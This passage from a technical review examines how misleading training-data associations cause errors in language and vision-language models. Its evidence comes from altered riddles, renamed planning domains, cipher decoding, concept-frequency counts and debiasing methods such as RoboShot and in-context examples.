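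Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that a model is right to expect a trick because most questions that look like riddles have one. They reply that the models still did not check whether this question needed a trick. Their reply is a fair point about how the models reached their answers, but it doesn't settle whether the answers were unreasonable.

Their scoring partly allows for this problem. They had planned to accept one answer per question, but found that some altered riddles also had valid inventive answers, so they accepted these in the main results. For example, a model could still say that the horse was called Sunday, provided the cowboy left on the day Monday. Going by the reported percentages, only about 5% of answers to altered riddles used a trick and still counted as correct. The conclusions were the same under the stricter one-answer rule.

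The most helpful reply may be to answer the question as written and add that it resembles a known riddle, but the scoring leaves little room for this. The prompt asked for a single answer, and the researchers excluded responses they classed as ambiguous, including those that gave several answers.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used stricter marking. Their markers compared each response with one stored answer, ignored other plausible explanations and chose "false" when in doubt. But the researchers revised a puzzle's wording if a model found an unintended but valid answer. They also rewrote 43 open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers.

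Some doubtful items remained. In one, three ants at the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. The intended answer is zero, because they all walk the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all gave three-quarters, the answer for ants that choose their directions at random. One response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". The item's wording is so odd that this looks like a sensible correction, but it counts as a failure.

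Many other errors are harder to explain as attempts to correct a slip in the puzzle's wording. A reader would have to add 98 missing people to turn the locker unpuzzle back into the original. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a puzzle about a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, adapted from a famous problem in which the rabbits multiply. The word "permanently" is unlikely to be a slip for its opposite. Yet a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long working before it answers, dismissed the literal reading as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth. A model without such training correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same.

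Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models not to use memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations that the question did not state. This raised the models' accuracy by only 5 to 10 percentage points, to between 28 and 56 per cent. If the models had mainly been correcting what they took to be slips in the question, telling them to take the text literally should have removed most of the errors. However, these models are fairly weak and may have failed some variants for lack of ability.

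Questions that aren't based on a famous puzzle give clearer evidence. *BrainBench* (2026) includes brainteasers in which an object has to travel with the person, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is usually sensible for a short trip, but the car has to be there to be washed. Models averaged 40 per cent on this kind of question. The misleading association is with short trips in general, so the errors are hard to explain as attempts to restore a misquoted riddle. Such attempts probably explain some failures on particular items, but not most of the pattern.

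### Models that reason before answering

Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the nine models used extended reasoning. This matters because a model that writes out the steps may work out that Monday comes three days after Friday. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro may have used extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues ran it with default settings, and Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, recorded long reasoning from the same model under its defaults. It may therefore have been reasoning when it scored highly on the altered riddles. Reasoning alone would not explain the high score, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Malek and colleagues class as a thinking model, scored only 47.0 per cent with the same kind of settings.

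Reasoning models generally did better on the unpuzzles. On the full set of 97, o3 solved 74.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.9 per cent, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-4o. Both reasoning models still did better on the originals. But on the subset of 64 puzzles with simple answers, o3 did slightly better on the unpuzzles than on the originals, so reasoning can remove the drop in score for at least some kinds of puzzle.

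Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared a thinking and a non-thinking model from each of three companies on their 149 variants:

| | Thinking model correct | Non-thinking model correct | Only the thinking model correct | Only the non-thinking model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89 | 44 | 48 | 3 |
| Google | 87 | 72 | 33 | 18 |
| Anthropic | 81 | 69 | 37 | 25 |

The thinking models did better in all three pairs, but the Google and Anthropic ones failed on many variants that their counterparts solved. Each pair consists of two different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A cleaner test would be to run one recent model on the same riddles with reasoning on and off.

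### Planning problems with unfamiliar names

Work on planning gives stronger evidence that newer models can manage without familiar wording. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the model receives rules for moving blocks and must list the moves that lead from one arrangement to another. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the familiar names, for example "pick up" with "attack" and "on top of" with "craves", so the model cannot rely on familiar words. The rules stay the same, so the old plan still works once its names are changed, unlike the old answer to an altered riddle.

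Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, found that renaming lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 92 to 18 per cent and that of most other models without reasoning training to nearly zero. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was more robust, but its accuracy still fell from 96 to 35 per cent.

QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent across 15 sets of new names. It did worst when the new words had a coherent meaning of their own, such as "plant" and "harvest", and better when they were unrelated. This suggests that misleading associations lower accuracy beyond the effect of losing helpful ones.

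Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that, as the model reasoned, its internal representations of the same action under different names became more alike. When they inserted representations from late in successful solutions into the early stages of new ones, accuracy rose from 33 to as much as 43 per cent. Long reasoning evidently helps the model give the words the meanings they have under the rules.

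Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and new tasks in seven other domains. They replaced every name with a random string and counted how many of the 360 tasks each model solved:

| | Familiar names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
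| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the best conventional planning program even when the names were random strings. The program solved 234 tasks with either set of names. The model's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, which could have let it draw on solutions from pretraining. But with random strings it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the other four, so recognition doesn't explain why its score fell so little.

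*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 97 per cent accuracy on four sets of planning tasks. Accuracy hardly varied between the sets, although two of them use altered names. The tasks come from PlanBench, an easier collection whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks.

Random strings remove the helpful association without adding a misleading one. They test how much a model depends on familiar words, while an altered riddle also tests whether the model avoids a familiar answer that is now wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both kinds of test. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, come closer to testing misleading names in planning. They trained a small language model to invent names that make other models' plans fail, and compared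 these names with random English words. The table gives the share of successful plans on two simple tasks.

| | Familiar names | Random words | Names trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |

The names were also effective against o4-mini, although the training had targeted only a DeepSeek model. When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the names into ordinary words, it recovered most of the meanings and then planned well with its translation. So the model could work out what the names meant but often failed to use this while planning.

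These results are a worst case, because the training selected names that cause failure. Some names may also cause failure for reasons unrelated to their ordinary meanings. Newer models may well be less affected by such names, since both models in the table date from 2025 and DeepSeek-R1 was already much more sensitive to random strings than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

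## Whether errors follow the statistics of the training data

In most of the tests so far, researchers inferred an association from a model's mistakes without counting how often the associated things appear together in the pretraining data. If a model errs because two things usually appear together there, researchers can use the counts to predict which items it will get wrong, and a failed prediction is evidence against the explanation.

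Companies rarely publish the training data for their leading models, so researchers often measure frequencies in a substitute dataset. For language models, this is usually a public collection of web text such as C4 or the Pile. Researchers can also use a smaller language model to estimate how probable a sentence is in ordinary text.

### Rarity and association

A model's accuracy can follow counts from its pretraining data for two reasons. If something is rare in the data, the model learns it poorly. An association can also make the model more likely to give a particular wrong answer, even about something it has learned well. Two of GPT-4's mistakes in the cipher experiments by McCoy and colleagues show the difference.

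GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, if they don't come, so be it" from the rot-13 cipher. Given the same sentence in rot-2, which moves each letter two places instead of 13, it answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". It made this error because rot-2 is rare. People often use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in web text as rot-2, so GPT-4 had probably seen far fewer examples of rot-2.

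Another message, encoded in rot-13, was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". GPT-4 could often decode rot-13, and "owl" is a familiar word, but "own" is much more likely after "of their", so this error is an effect of association. More web text of the same kind would contain more examples of rot-2, but "own" would still follow "of their" far more often than "owl".

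The two effects can also combine. When GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher, it sometimes produced famous text instead. For example, it decoded a rot-10 message about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

### Probable and improbable answers

To test the influence of probable answers, McCoy and colleagues started with 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. They made a second set by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling all but the first and last words of each sentence in the second. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable the sentences were. The three sets were about equally improbable in coded form, so only the answers differed in probability.

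GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. It showed the same pattern on other tasks with a single correct answer:

| Task | Ordinary sentence as the answer | Shuffled sentence as the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

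In the last task, the question contains almost the same text as the answer, so an improbable question may explain part of the drop.

Rarity could explain some of the drop on the cipher task too. The coded form of "time" probably appears more often in GPT-4's training data than the coded form of "emit", so GPT-4 may handle it more accurately. But accuracy also fell between the second and third sets, which contain the same words in a different order, so rare words can't explain the whole drop.

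The clearest evidence for an association comes from sentences in which the researchers replaced one word with a similar but unlikely one, such as "own" with "owl". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each gave the usual sentence more often than the correct one. Random decoding errors would seldom produce exactly the more probable word.

A model can wrongly replace a common word with a rarer one. GPT-4 decoded a rot-2 message beginning "This decision was influenced" as "This decryption was engineered". Word frequency alone would not predict this error, because "decryption" is much rarer than "decision", but "decryption" is closely associated with the instructions, which were about ciphers and decoding.

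Counting tasks show a similar effect. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30, but only 17 per cent when there were 29. The number 30 is more common in text than 29, which may explain some of the correct answers better than counting does.

Larger numbers are harder to count to and also rarer in text, so McCoy and colleagues compared common numbers with neighbours at most two higher or lower. The models were still much more accurate on the common numbers.

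### Common and rare tasks

McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 decode ordinary sentences in all 25 shift ciphers. It scored 82 per cent on rot-1 and 76 per cent on rot-3, but 2 per cent on rot-2. Rot-2 takes no more work than rot-3, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The three most common shifts in C4 are rot-1, the simplest example of a shift cipher; rot-3, which Julius Caesar used; and rot-13. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on these three and below 3 per cent on the other 22.

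The counts in C4 don't perfectly predict GPT-4's accuracy. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents. This is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. This is a weakness of using C4 as a stand-in, because researchers can attribute a failed prediction to differences between C4 and the real training data.

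GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order, but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which appears in C4 about 150 times less often. For numbers, ascending and descending order appear in C4 about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82 and 80 per cent respectively. Sorting in reverse is therefore not hard in itself, although going backwards through the alphabet may be.

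### Reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 points compared with 38. Reasoning made o1 much better at decoding but no less sensitive to how probable the answer was.

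On rare tasks, o1 performed almost as well as on common ones. GPT-4 had scored 76 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 3 per cent when using the second letters. On the same two tasks, o1 scored 100 and 99.9 per cent, although it needed much longer reasoning for the second letters.

Some of the differences returned on harder versions of the tasks, so equal scores on an easy test don't rule out an effect of rarity. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It decoded rot-13 and rot-12 about equally well when the sentences were ordinary, but did better on rot-13 when they were less probable.

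It is unclear whether anyone has repeated these experiments on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The figures for o1 may not hold for them, especially for those that can write and run programs. A short program decodes an improbable sentence as reliably as an ordinary one, and McCoy and colleagues suggested code as a possible remedy.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) describes a related cipher test of three small models. The researchers showed each model strings of random letters and measured the probability it assigned to each of the 26 possible shifts, including no shift. Random letters give no evidence for any shift, so a consistent preference must come from the model. The test therefore measures the general probability of an answer, one of the two factors in the Bayesian account, separately from its fit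 to the input.

None of the models treated the shifts as equally likely. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured small shifts, and the larger version strongly preferred one in particular. The researchers suggest this strong preference may reflect Caesar's shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its preferences more widely. The study did not compare these preferences with counts from training data, and a model might favour certain small numbers even in questions unrelated to ciphers.

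### Concepts in image collections

Researchers can count how often concepts appear in the real training data of image-text classifiers, because several large collections are public. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compiled 4,029 concepts, mostly objects but also places and activities, from 27 tests and counted each one in public collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs.

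Captions often don't describe their pictures, so the researchers counted a pair as containing a concept only if the caption named it and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. The caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5 to 36 per cent of pairs, depending on the collection.

They compared the counts with the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models trained on the same collections. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

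$$A(c)\approx a+b\,\log_{10} f(c)$$

Here $f(c)$ is the number of pairs that contain concept $c$, $A(c)$ is the accuracy on that concept, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the test. If $b$ is 10 points, each tenfold increase in pairs raises accuracy by 10 points. A model that recognises a concept 40 per cent of the time with 1,000 pairs would then need 10,000 pairs to reach 50 per cent and 100,000 to reach 60.

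Models may do better on common concepts only because those concepts have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. Udandarao and colleagues checked this by removing the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a collection of 200 million and training a new model on the rest. The new model's overall accuracy fell substantially, but its accuracy on a concept still rose with the logarithm of how often that concept appeared in the training data.

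Models trained on 30 million artificial images with generated captions also scored higher on concepts that were more common in their training data. Because that collection has a different mix of common and rare concepts from ordinary web data, this result makes it less likely that common concepts score higher only because they are easier to recognise. A more direct test would compare scores on the same concept across models trained on collections that contain different numbers of examples of it.

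The researchers also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as "wormsnake" and "tropical kingbird". OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 45.3 per cent on it, compared with 75.5 per cent on ImageNet. The paper's main text reports drops of up to 20 percentage points, but its full results show drops of up to 37. Stronger models lost less, and the best one, trained on filtered data, fell from 83.4 to 71.9 per cent. Rarity may not explain the whole drop, because the rare concepts include many similar species and aircraft models that would be hard to tell apart even with plenty of training pictures.

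Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's results are not truly "zero-shot". They use the term to mean recognising concepts absent from pretraining, not doing a task without labelled examples.

The study counted each concept separately, so it is evidence about rarity, not association. A count for "polar bear" alone predicts the same accuracy on snow and on grass, so it cannot explain why CLIP does worse on grass. To test whether an association explains the difference, researchers would have to count how often polar bears appear with each background. The image tagger can find several concepts in one picture, including some types of place, so the same method could probably be extended to pairs of concepts.

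Word frequency also predicts accuracy less reliably for very common words. In two of the smaller collections, accuracy dipped for the most frequent concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suggest this is because many of these words have several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", or cover things that look very different, such as "dog".

### Numbers and arithmetic

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, studied arithmetic in models trained on the Pile, so they too could count in the real training data. They asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" and counted how often the first number appeared in the Pile. Their main measure is the difference in accuracy between the most and least common tenth of these numbers:

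$$\Delta = A_{\text{most common 10\%}}-A_{\text{least common 10\%}}$$

The largest model they tested, GPT-J-6B, gave these results:

| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Overall accuracy | Difference $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4% | 18.0 points |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 0 | 1.6% | 8.4 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |

Nearly all the useful evidence comes from few-shot prompts, because the model could hardly do the tasks zero-shot. Adding two examples to the prompt raised its accuracy on addition from 1.6 to 88.2 per cent. Many of its zero-shot failures therefore probably came from misunderstanding the question or the form the answer should take.

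Even the less common numbers in the study appear millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data, but particular calculations with them may appear much less often. The difference for multiplication with two examples grew to 89.9 points when Razeghi and colleagues counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer. GPT-J may therefore have recalled some products instead of calculating them.

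But common numbers are also easier to work with. Small and round numbers appear often in text, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 regardless of how often either number appears in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues point out that accuracy differed by more than 20 points between questions with 24 and questions with 23, though the numbers are nearly the same size. One such pair is only weak evidence that frequency itself matters, and their main comparison does not match numbers by size, whereas McCoy and colleagues did so in their counting test.

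When Razeghi and colleagues replaced the words "times" and "plus" with the symbol "#", so that the model had to infer the operation from the examples, the difference in accuracy between common and rare numbers grew as they added examples. For multiplication, it rose from 14.1 points with two examples to 39.6 with sixteen. They suggest that the examples may direct the model towards patterns from pretraining. But overall accuracy also rose, from 3.1 to 11.0 per cent, and the difference cannot be large when a model fails on nearly every number.

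With eight examples, GPT-J converted decades into years correctly 99.6 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference how often the number and the word "decade" appeared together in the Pile. This task only requires adding a zero, so the model may have learned a general rule. At such high accuracy, though, a small effect of rarity would be hard to see.

Like the concept study, these results mainly concern rarity. They show where the model was wrong, but not which numbers it gave instead. Evidence for a misleading association would be wrong answers that often appear near the question's numbers in the training data, much as "own" often follows "of their".

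Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that the counts cause the differences in accuracy. They cite stronger evidence from Kassner and colleagues (2020) and Wei and colleagues (2021), who varied the pretraining data. Both studies found that frequency affected what a model learned, such as whether it memorised a fact or applied a grammatical rule to a verb. A comparable experiment on association would change how often two things appear together without changing how often each appears overall.

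## What changes when the association is weakened

Researchers can weaken an association in a model after training, instead of changing the training data. They usually do this to repair the model, but the results also help explain its errors. If the model answers correctly once the association is weaker, it already had the ability it needed, and the association was overriding it.

If a repair meant to weaken the association raises accuracy, that suggests the association caused the errors. In a test with two labels, though, accuracy has to hold up for both, because any change that reverses the model's answers also turns wrong ones into right ones. If accuracy doesn't rise, the association may still be the cause, because the repair may not have weakened it.

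### Subtracting the background

*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboShot, a method that subtracts a misleading feature from an image's embedding before the model compares it with the captions. The paper illustrates this with a picture of a landbird over water.

Suppose that embeddings have only two components, one for the background and one for the bird. Land is the negative of water, and waterbird is the negative of landbird. The image is

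$$x = 0.7\,\text{water} + 0.3\,\text{landbird}$$

The captions also have a background component, because the model has learned to associate each type of bird with its usual surroundings:

$$c_{\text{waterbird}} = 0.4\,\text{water} - 0.6\,\text{landbird},\qquad c_{\text{landbird}} = -0.4\,\text{water} + 0.6\,\text{landbird}$$

The model scores a caption by multiplying each component of the caption by the matching component of the image and adding the results. "Waterbird" scores 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1 and "landbird" scores −0.1, so the model classifies the image as "waterbird".

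RoboShot uses a language model to find the direction to subtract. Asked for misleading differences between waterbirds and landbirds, the language model might list "water background" and "land background". The difference between the embeddings of these two phrases gives the direction $v$. It is unlikely to be exact, so in the example it also contains a little of the bird: $v = 0.9\,\text{water} + 0.1\,\text{landbird}$. RoboShot removes the part of $x$ that lies along $v$:

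$$x' = x-\frac{x\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v = x-\frac{0.66}{0.82}\,v = -0.0244\,\text{water} + 0.2195\,\text{landbird}$$

"Landbird" now scores 0.14 and "waterbird" −0.14, so the prediction changes from "waterbird" to "landbird". A further step strengthens features that the language model lists as real differences between the two, such as beak length, and raises the score for "landbird" to 0.26.

The embedding contained a landbird component from the start, but the water component outweighed it. The subtraction added no information about the bird. If the landbird component had been zero, removing an exact water direction would have left nothing to base an answer on.

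The subtraction weakens support for the correct answer in aligned cases. With the same numbers, the correct caption for a landbird on land scores 0.46 before the subtraction and 0.24 after it. That answer is still right, but the answer for a landbird that looks slightly like a waterbird, with a bird component of −0.1, goes from right to wrong on the same land background. Adila and colleagues also found, in real embeddings, that removing the misleading features moved conflicting cases towards the correct answer and aligned cases away from it.

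### How well subtraction works

RoboShot raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds from 27.9 to 54.4 per cent. Most of the gain came from subtraction, the step that weakens the association. Subtraction alone raised accuracy to 50.4 per cent, while strengthening the useful features alone raised it to 30.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the association caused many of the errors. Random guessing would be right half the time, however, so the result is weaker evidence that the model can recognise the birds in its worst group.

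Adila and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.98 per cent in worst-group accuracy over several baselines, across nine image and text datasets. Over ordinary zero-shot use of the same models alone, the average gain across the 25 results in their main tables is 6.4 points. Worst-group accuracy rose in 22 of those results and fell in three.

The result depends heavily on which language model lists the misleading features. The table gives worst-group accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32. The groups are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in PACS, and four older image collections in VLCS.

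| Source of the features | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary zero-shot use) | 27.9% | 72.7% | 82.1% | 20.5% |
| ChatGPT | 54.4% | 80.5% | 86.3% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA | 36.5% | 82.0% | 71.9% | 18.2% |
| GPT-2 | 39.9% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 26.1% |
| Flan-T5 | 32.4% | 68.2% | 80.3% | 20.5% |

With the weaker language models (LLaMA, GPT-2 and Flan-T5), RoboShot beats ordinary zero-shot use in only 6 of the 12 results in the table, although the paper states that it still beats ordinary zero-shot use with these models.

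Naming the right association may not be enough either. In a separate test on Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues supplied the words "land" and "water" themselves. Subtracting the difference between the two embeddings raised worst-group accuracy only from 29.6 to 31.5 per cent. They suspected that the embedding of "land" also captured things that often appear with land, such as sky and cattle. When they averaged the embeddings of many related terms to cancel these out, worst-group accuracy reached 55.1 per cent, although average accuracy fell from 86.6 to 78.8 per cent. Someone who tried only the single words might have wrongly concluded that the background hardly mattered.

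On Waterbirds, RoboShot lowered the worst-group accuracy of ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, from 50.3 to 41.0 per cent. ALIGN's text embeddings hardly separated the misleading features from the useful ones, so subtracting the misleading features probably removed information about the birds too.

A simpler repair is to mention the background in the captions, as in "landbird with water background". The extra captions often didn't help, though in theory they could let a model correct more of its errors. Worst-group accuracy rose from 27.9 to 43.5 per cent for CLIP ViT-B/32, but fell from 27.3 to 10.4 per cent for the larger ViT-L/14 and from 50.3 to 5.8 per cent for ALIGN.

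### Choosing a better prompt

SAGE, the method that Ye and colleagues developed, does not need anyone to name the association. It tries 80 general prompt templates on each image. For each template $j$, it measures the gap between the most similar and the least similar caption:

$$\sigma_j=\max_i \cos\big(f(x),g(t_{i,j})\big)-\min_i \cos\big(f(x),g(t_{i,j})\big)$$

Here $t_{i,j}$ is the caption for class $i$ in template $j$. SAGE classifies the image using the template with the largest gap, on the theory that a template less affected by the background separates the classes more clearly. This is questionable because a strong association can also create a large gap in favour of the wrong class.

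Ye and colleagues compared SAGE with RoboShot and with TIE*, a method that Lu, Chai and Wang introduced in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (2025). TIE* uses a description of the misleading feature to guess which images contain it, and then removes its influence from the image embeddings. All the figures are worst-group accuracies from Ye and colleagues' own runs, averaged over five models:

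| | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero-shot use | 36.7% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 23.0% |
| RoboShot | 41.5% | 79.5% | 78.0% | 30.1% |
| TIE* | 38.4% | 69.8% | 77.2% | 31.7% |
| SAGE | 44.9% | 80.6% | 81.9% | 33.8% |

The effects vary widely between models, which the averages do not show. On Waterbirds, TIE* raised CLIP ViT-B/32 from 27.5 to 55.8 per cent but lowered AltCLIP, a multilingual relative of CLIP, from 37.2 to 21.0. RoboShot brought ViT-B/32 to only 39.3 per cent in these runs, 15 points below the original result, perhaps because the language model listed different features.

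Part of SAGE's gain comes from using other templates. A random template averaged 40.1 per cent accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group, and choosing the template by its gap added about 5 points. For one of the five models, CLIP ResNet-50, the random template did better than SAGE. But on CelebA, templates with larger gaps tended to have higher worst-group accuracy in all five models, so the gap is some indication of which prompts are less misleading.

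PACS and VLCS provide weaker evidence about associations than the other two tests. A model may do badly on sketches because they are hard to recognise, regardless of what it has learned to associate with them.

### Training a model to unlearn an association

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) changes the model's parameters. In one version of the method, the researchers split each picture into a view that shows only the object and another that shows only the background. They ask the model whether the object is present and train it to minimise

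$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{object}}\big[\log P(\text{yes})\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{background}}\big[\log P(\text{yes})\big]$$

The first term raises the probability of "yes" when the object is visible, and the second lowers it when only the background is visible. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model forgets. Another version uses whole pictures. It keeps the model's answers for pictures of the object without its usual surroundings, and unlearns its answers for pictures of the surroundings without the object. It leaves out pictures with both, because unlearning the answers for them could make the model worse at recognising the object.

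The paper reports fewer errors of this kind in LLaVA, two Qwen models and CLIP, mostly without a loss of overall performance. This is less direct evidence about the original model than an edit to an embedding, because training can teach a model something new. But in the vision-language models, the image encoder stayed fixed, so any visual information the trained model used must already have been in the encoder's output.

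### Worked examples in the prompt

The most detailed experiment adds worked examples to the prompt without changing the model's parameters. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, researchers at Princeton University tested models on animals' legs, animals' colours, the shapes of traffic signs, the directions objects face, and objects' relative positions. The final set had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 edited ones, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Two people labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept it only if both gave that answer. They rejected 426 of the 936 edited pictures.

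Each worked example consisted of a picture, the question and the right answer. The researchers balanced the examples so that each possible answer appeared about equally often, and they mixed usual and edited pictures where they could. They tried ten sets of examples for each task and averaged the results.

With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points of accuracy on edited pictures and 2.9 points on usual ones. The 32B model gained 15.1 points on edited pictures and lost 1.6 points on usual ones. Much smaller models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited pictures.

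The size of the gains is uncertain because the paper's numbers don't fully agree. With this mix of pictures, the 32B model's changes on edited and usual pictures would give an overall gain of about 5.7 points, but the paper reports 9.7. Still, every breakdown for the two largest models shows a much larger gain on edited pictures than on usual ones.

### A mixture of routes

The researchers describe a model's answer as a mixture of different routes to it:

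$$p(A\mid I,Q,D)=\sum_{s} p(A\mid I,Q,s)\;p(s\mid I,Q,D)$$

$I$ is the picture, $Q$ the question, $D$ the set of worked examples and $A$ the answer. Each $s$ is a route to the answer, such as recognising a peacock and recalling that it has two legs, or counting the legs in the picture. In this formula the examples change only how much weight each route gets, not how well the model counts.

This extends the two-route estimate for CounterCount. Suppose again that the association always gives the usual answer and that looking at the picture gives the right answer at a rate $v$. If worked examples reduce the association's share of the answers from $q$ to $q'$, accuracy changes by

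$$\Delta_{\text{edited}}=(q-q')\,v,\qquad \Delta_{\text{usual}}=-(q-q')(1-v)$$

If $v$ is 0.9 and the examples lead the model to base 10 more answers in every 100 on the picture instead of the association, accuracy rises by 9 points on edited pictures and falls by 1 on usual ones. The 32B model's gain and loss are in almost exactly this ratio. The 235B model's accuracy rose on usual pictures, which this shift cannot explain, so the examples must also have helped that model in some other way, perhaps by clarifying the question.

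A control test checked for such help with plain shapes and simple objects for which the model had no usual answer to recall. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B with no examples and with 16.

| Task | Simple pictures, no usual answer | Usual and edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 93.8% → 95.5% | 33.0% → 53.7% |
| Colour | 100% → 100% | 80.8% → 92.3% |
| Shape | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 97.3% |
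| Direction | 78.2% → 99.7% | 77.5% → 84.2% |
| Relative position | 80.8% → 92.8% | 69.2% → 72.2% |

For counting, colour and shape, there is good evidence that the model has the ability but the association overrides it. The model could already do these tasks on simple pictures, and the examples helped mainly when the model had to overcome a usual answer. For direction and relative position, the examples helped even more on the simple pictures, so they may have helped by showing what "front" or "behind" meant in the question.

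All five model families improved when given examples, by 9.7 to 30.3 points at around 30 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 gained the most, but examples also raised its score on direction in the simple pictures from 15.0 to 99.9 per cent. Those pictures had no association to override, so without examples it had probably misunderstood the question or the form of the answer.

In another control, the researchers replaced all the names with phrases such as "target shape", so the model had to work out from the examples what to look for. They treat this as a test of learning the task, since the question could be unclear without examples.

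### What the examples contribute

A longer prompt might help by itself, or the examples might only show how to write the answer. To find out, the researchers varied the 16 examples that Qwen3-VL 32B saw before counting animals' legs:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4% |
| Counting plain shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6% |
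| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |
| Counting animals' legs, with the pictures left blank | 28.4% |

Blank pictures made the model worse, so length and answer format explain little of the gain. Examples with plain shapes contain no animals, so they cannot reveal that some animals in the test have unusual numbers of legs. They still produced about half of the full gain, so showing the model that the task was to count was enough to make it rely less on the association.

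The other half may come partly from learning how common exceptions are. In the full set of examples, three-legged and five-legged animals were about as frequent as four-legged ones, so a model that adjusts to those frequencies would favor "four" less. That still counts as weakening the association. The model must still use the picture to determine how many legs a particular animal has.

Large models also depended on correct answers in the examples. Shuffling the answers in 32 examples with simple pictures lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B from 81.1 to 57.5 per cent. The 2B model's accuracy stayed at about 63 per cent, so it was apparently not learning from the examples.

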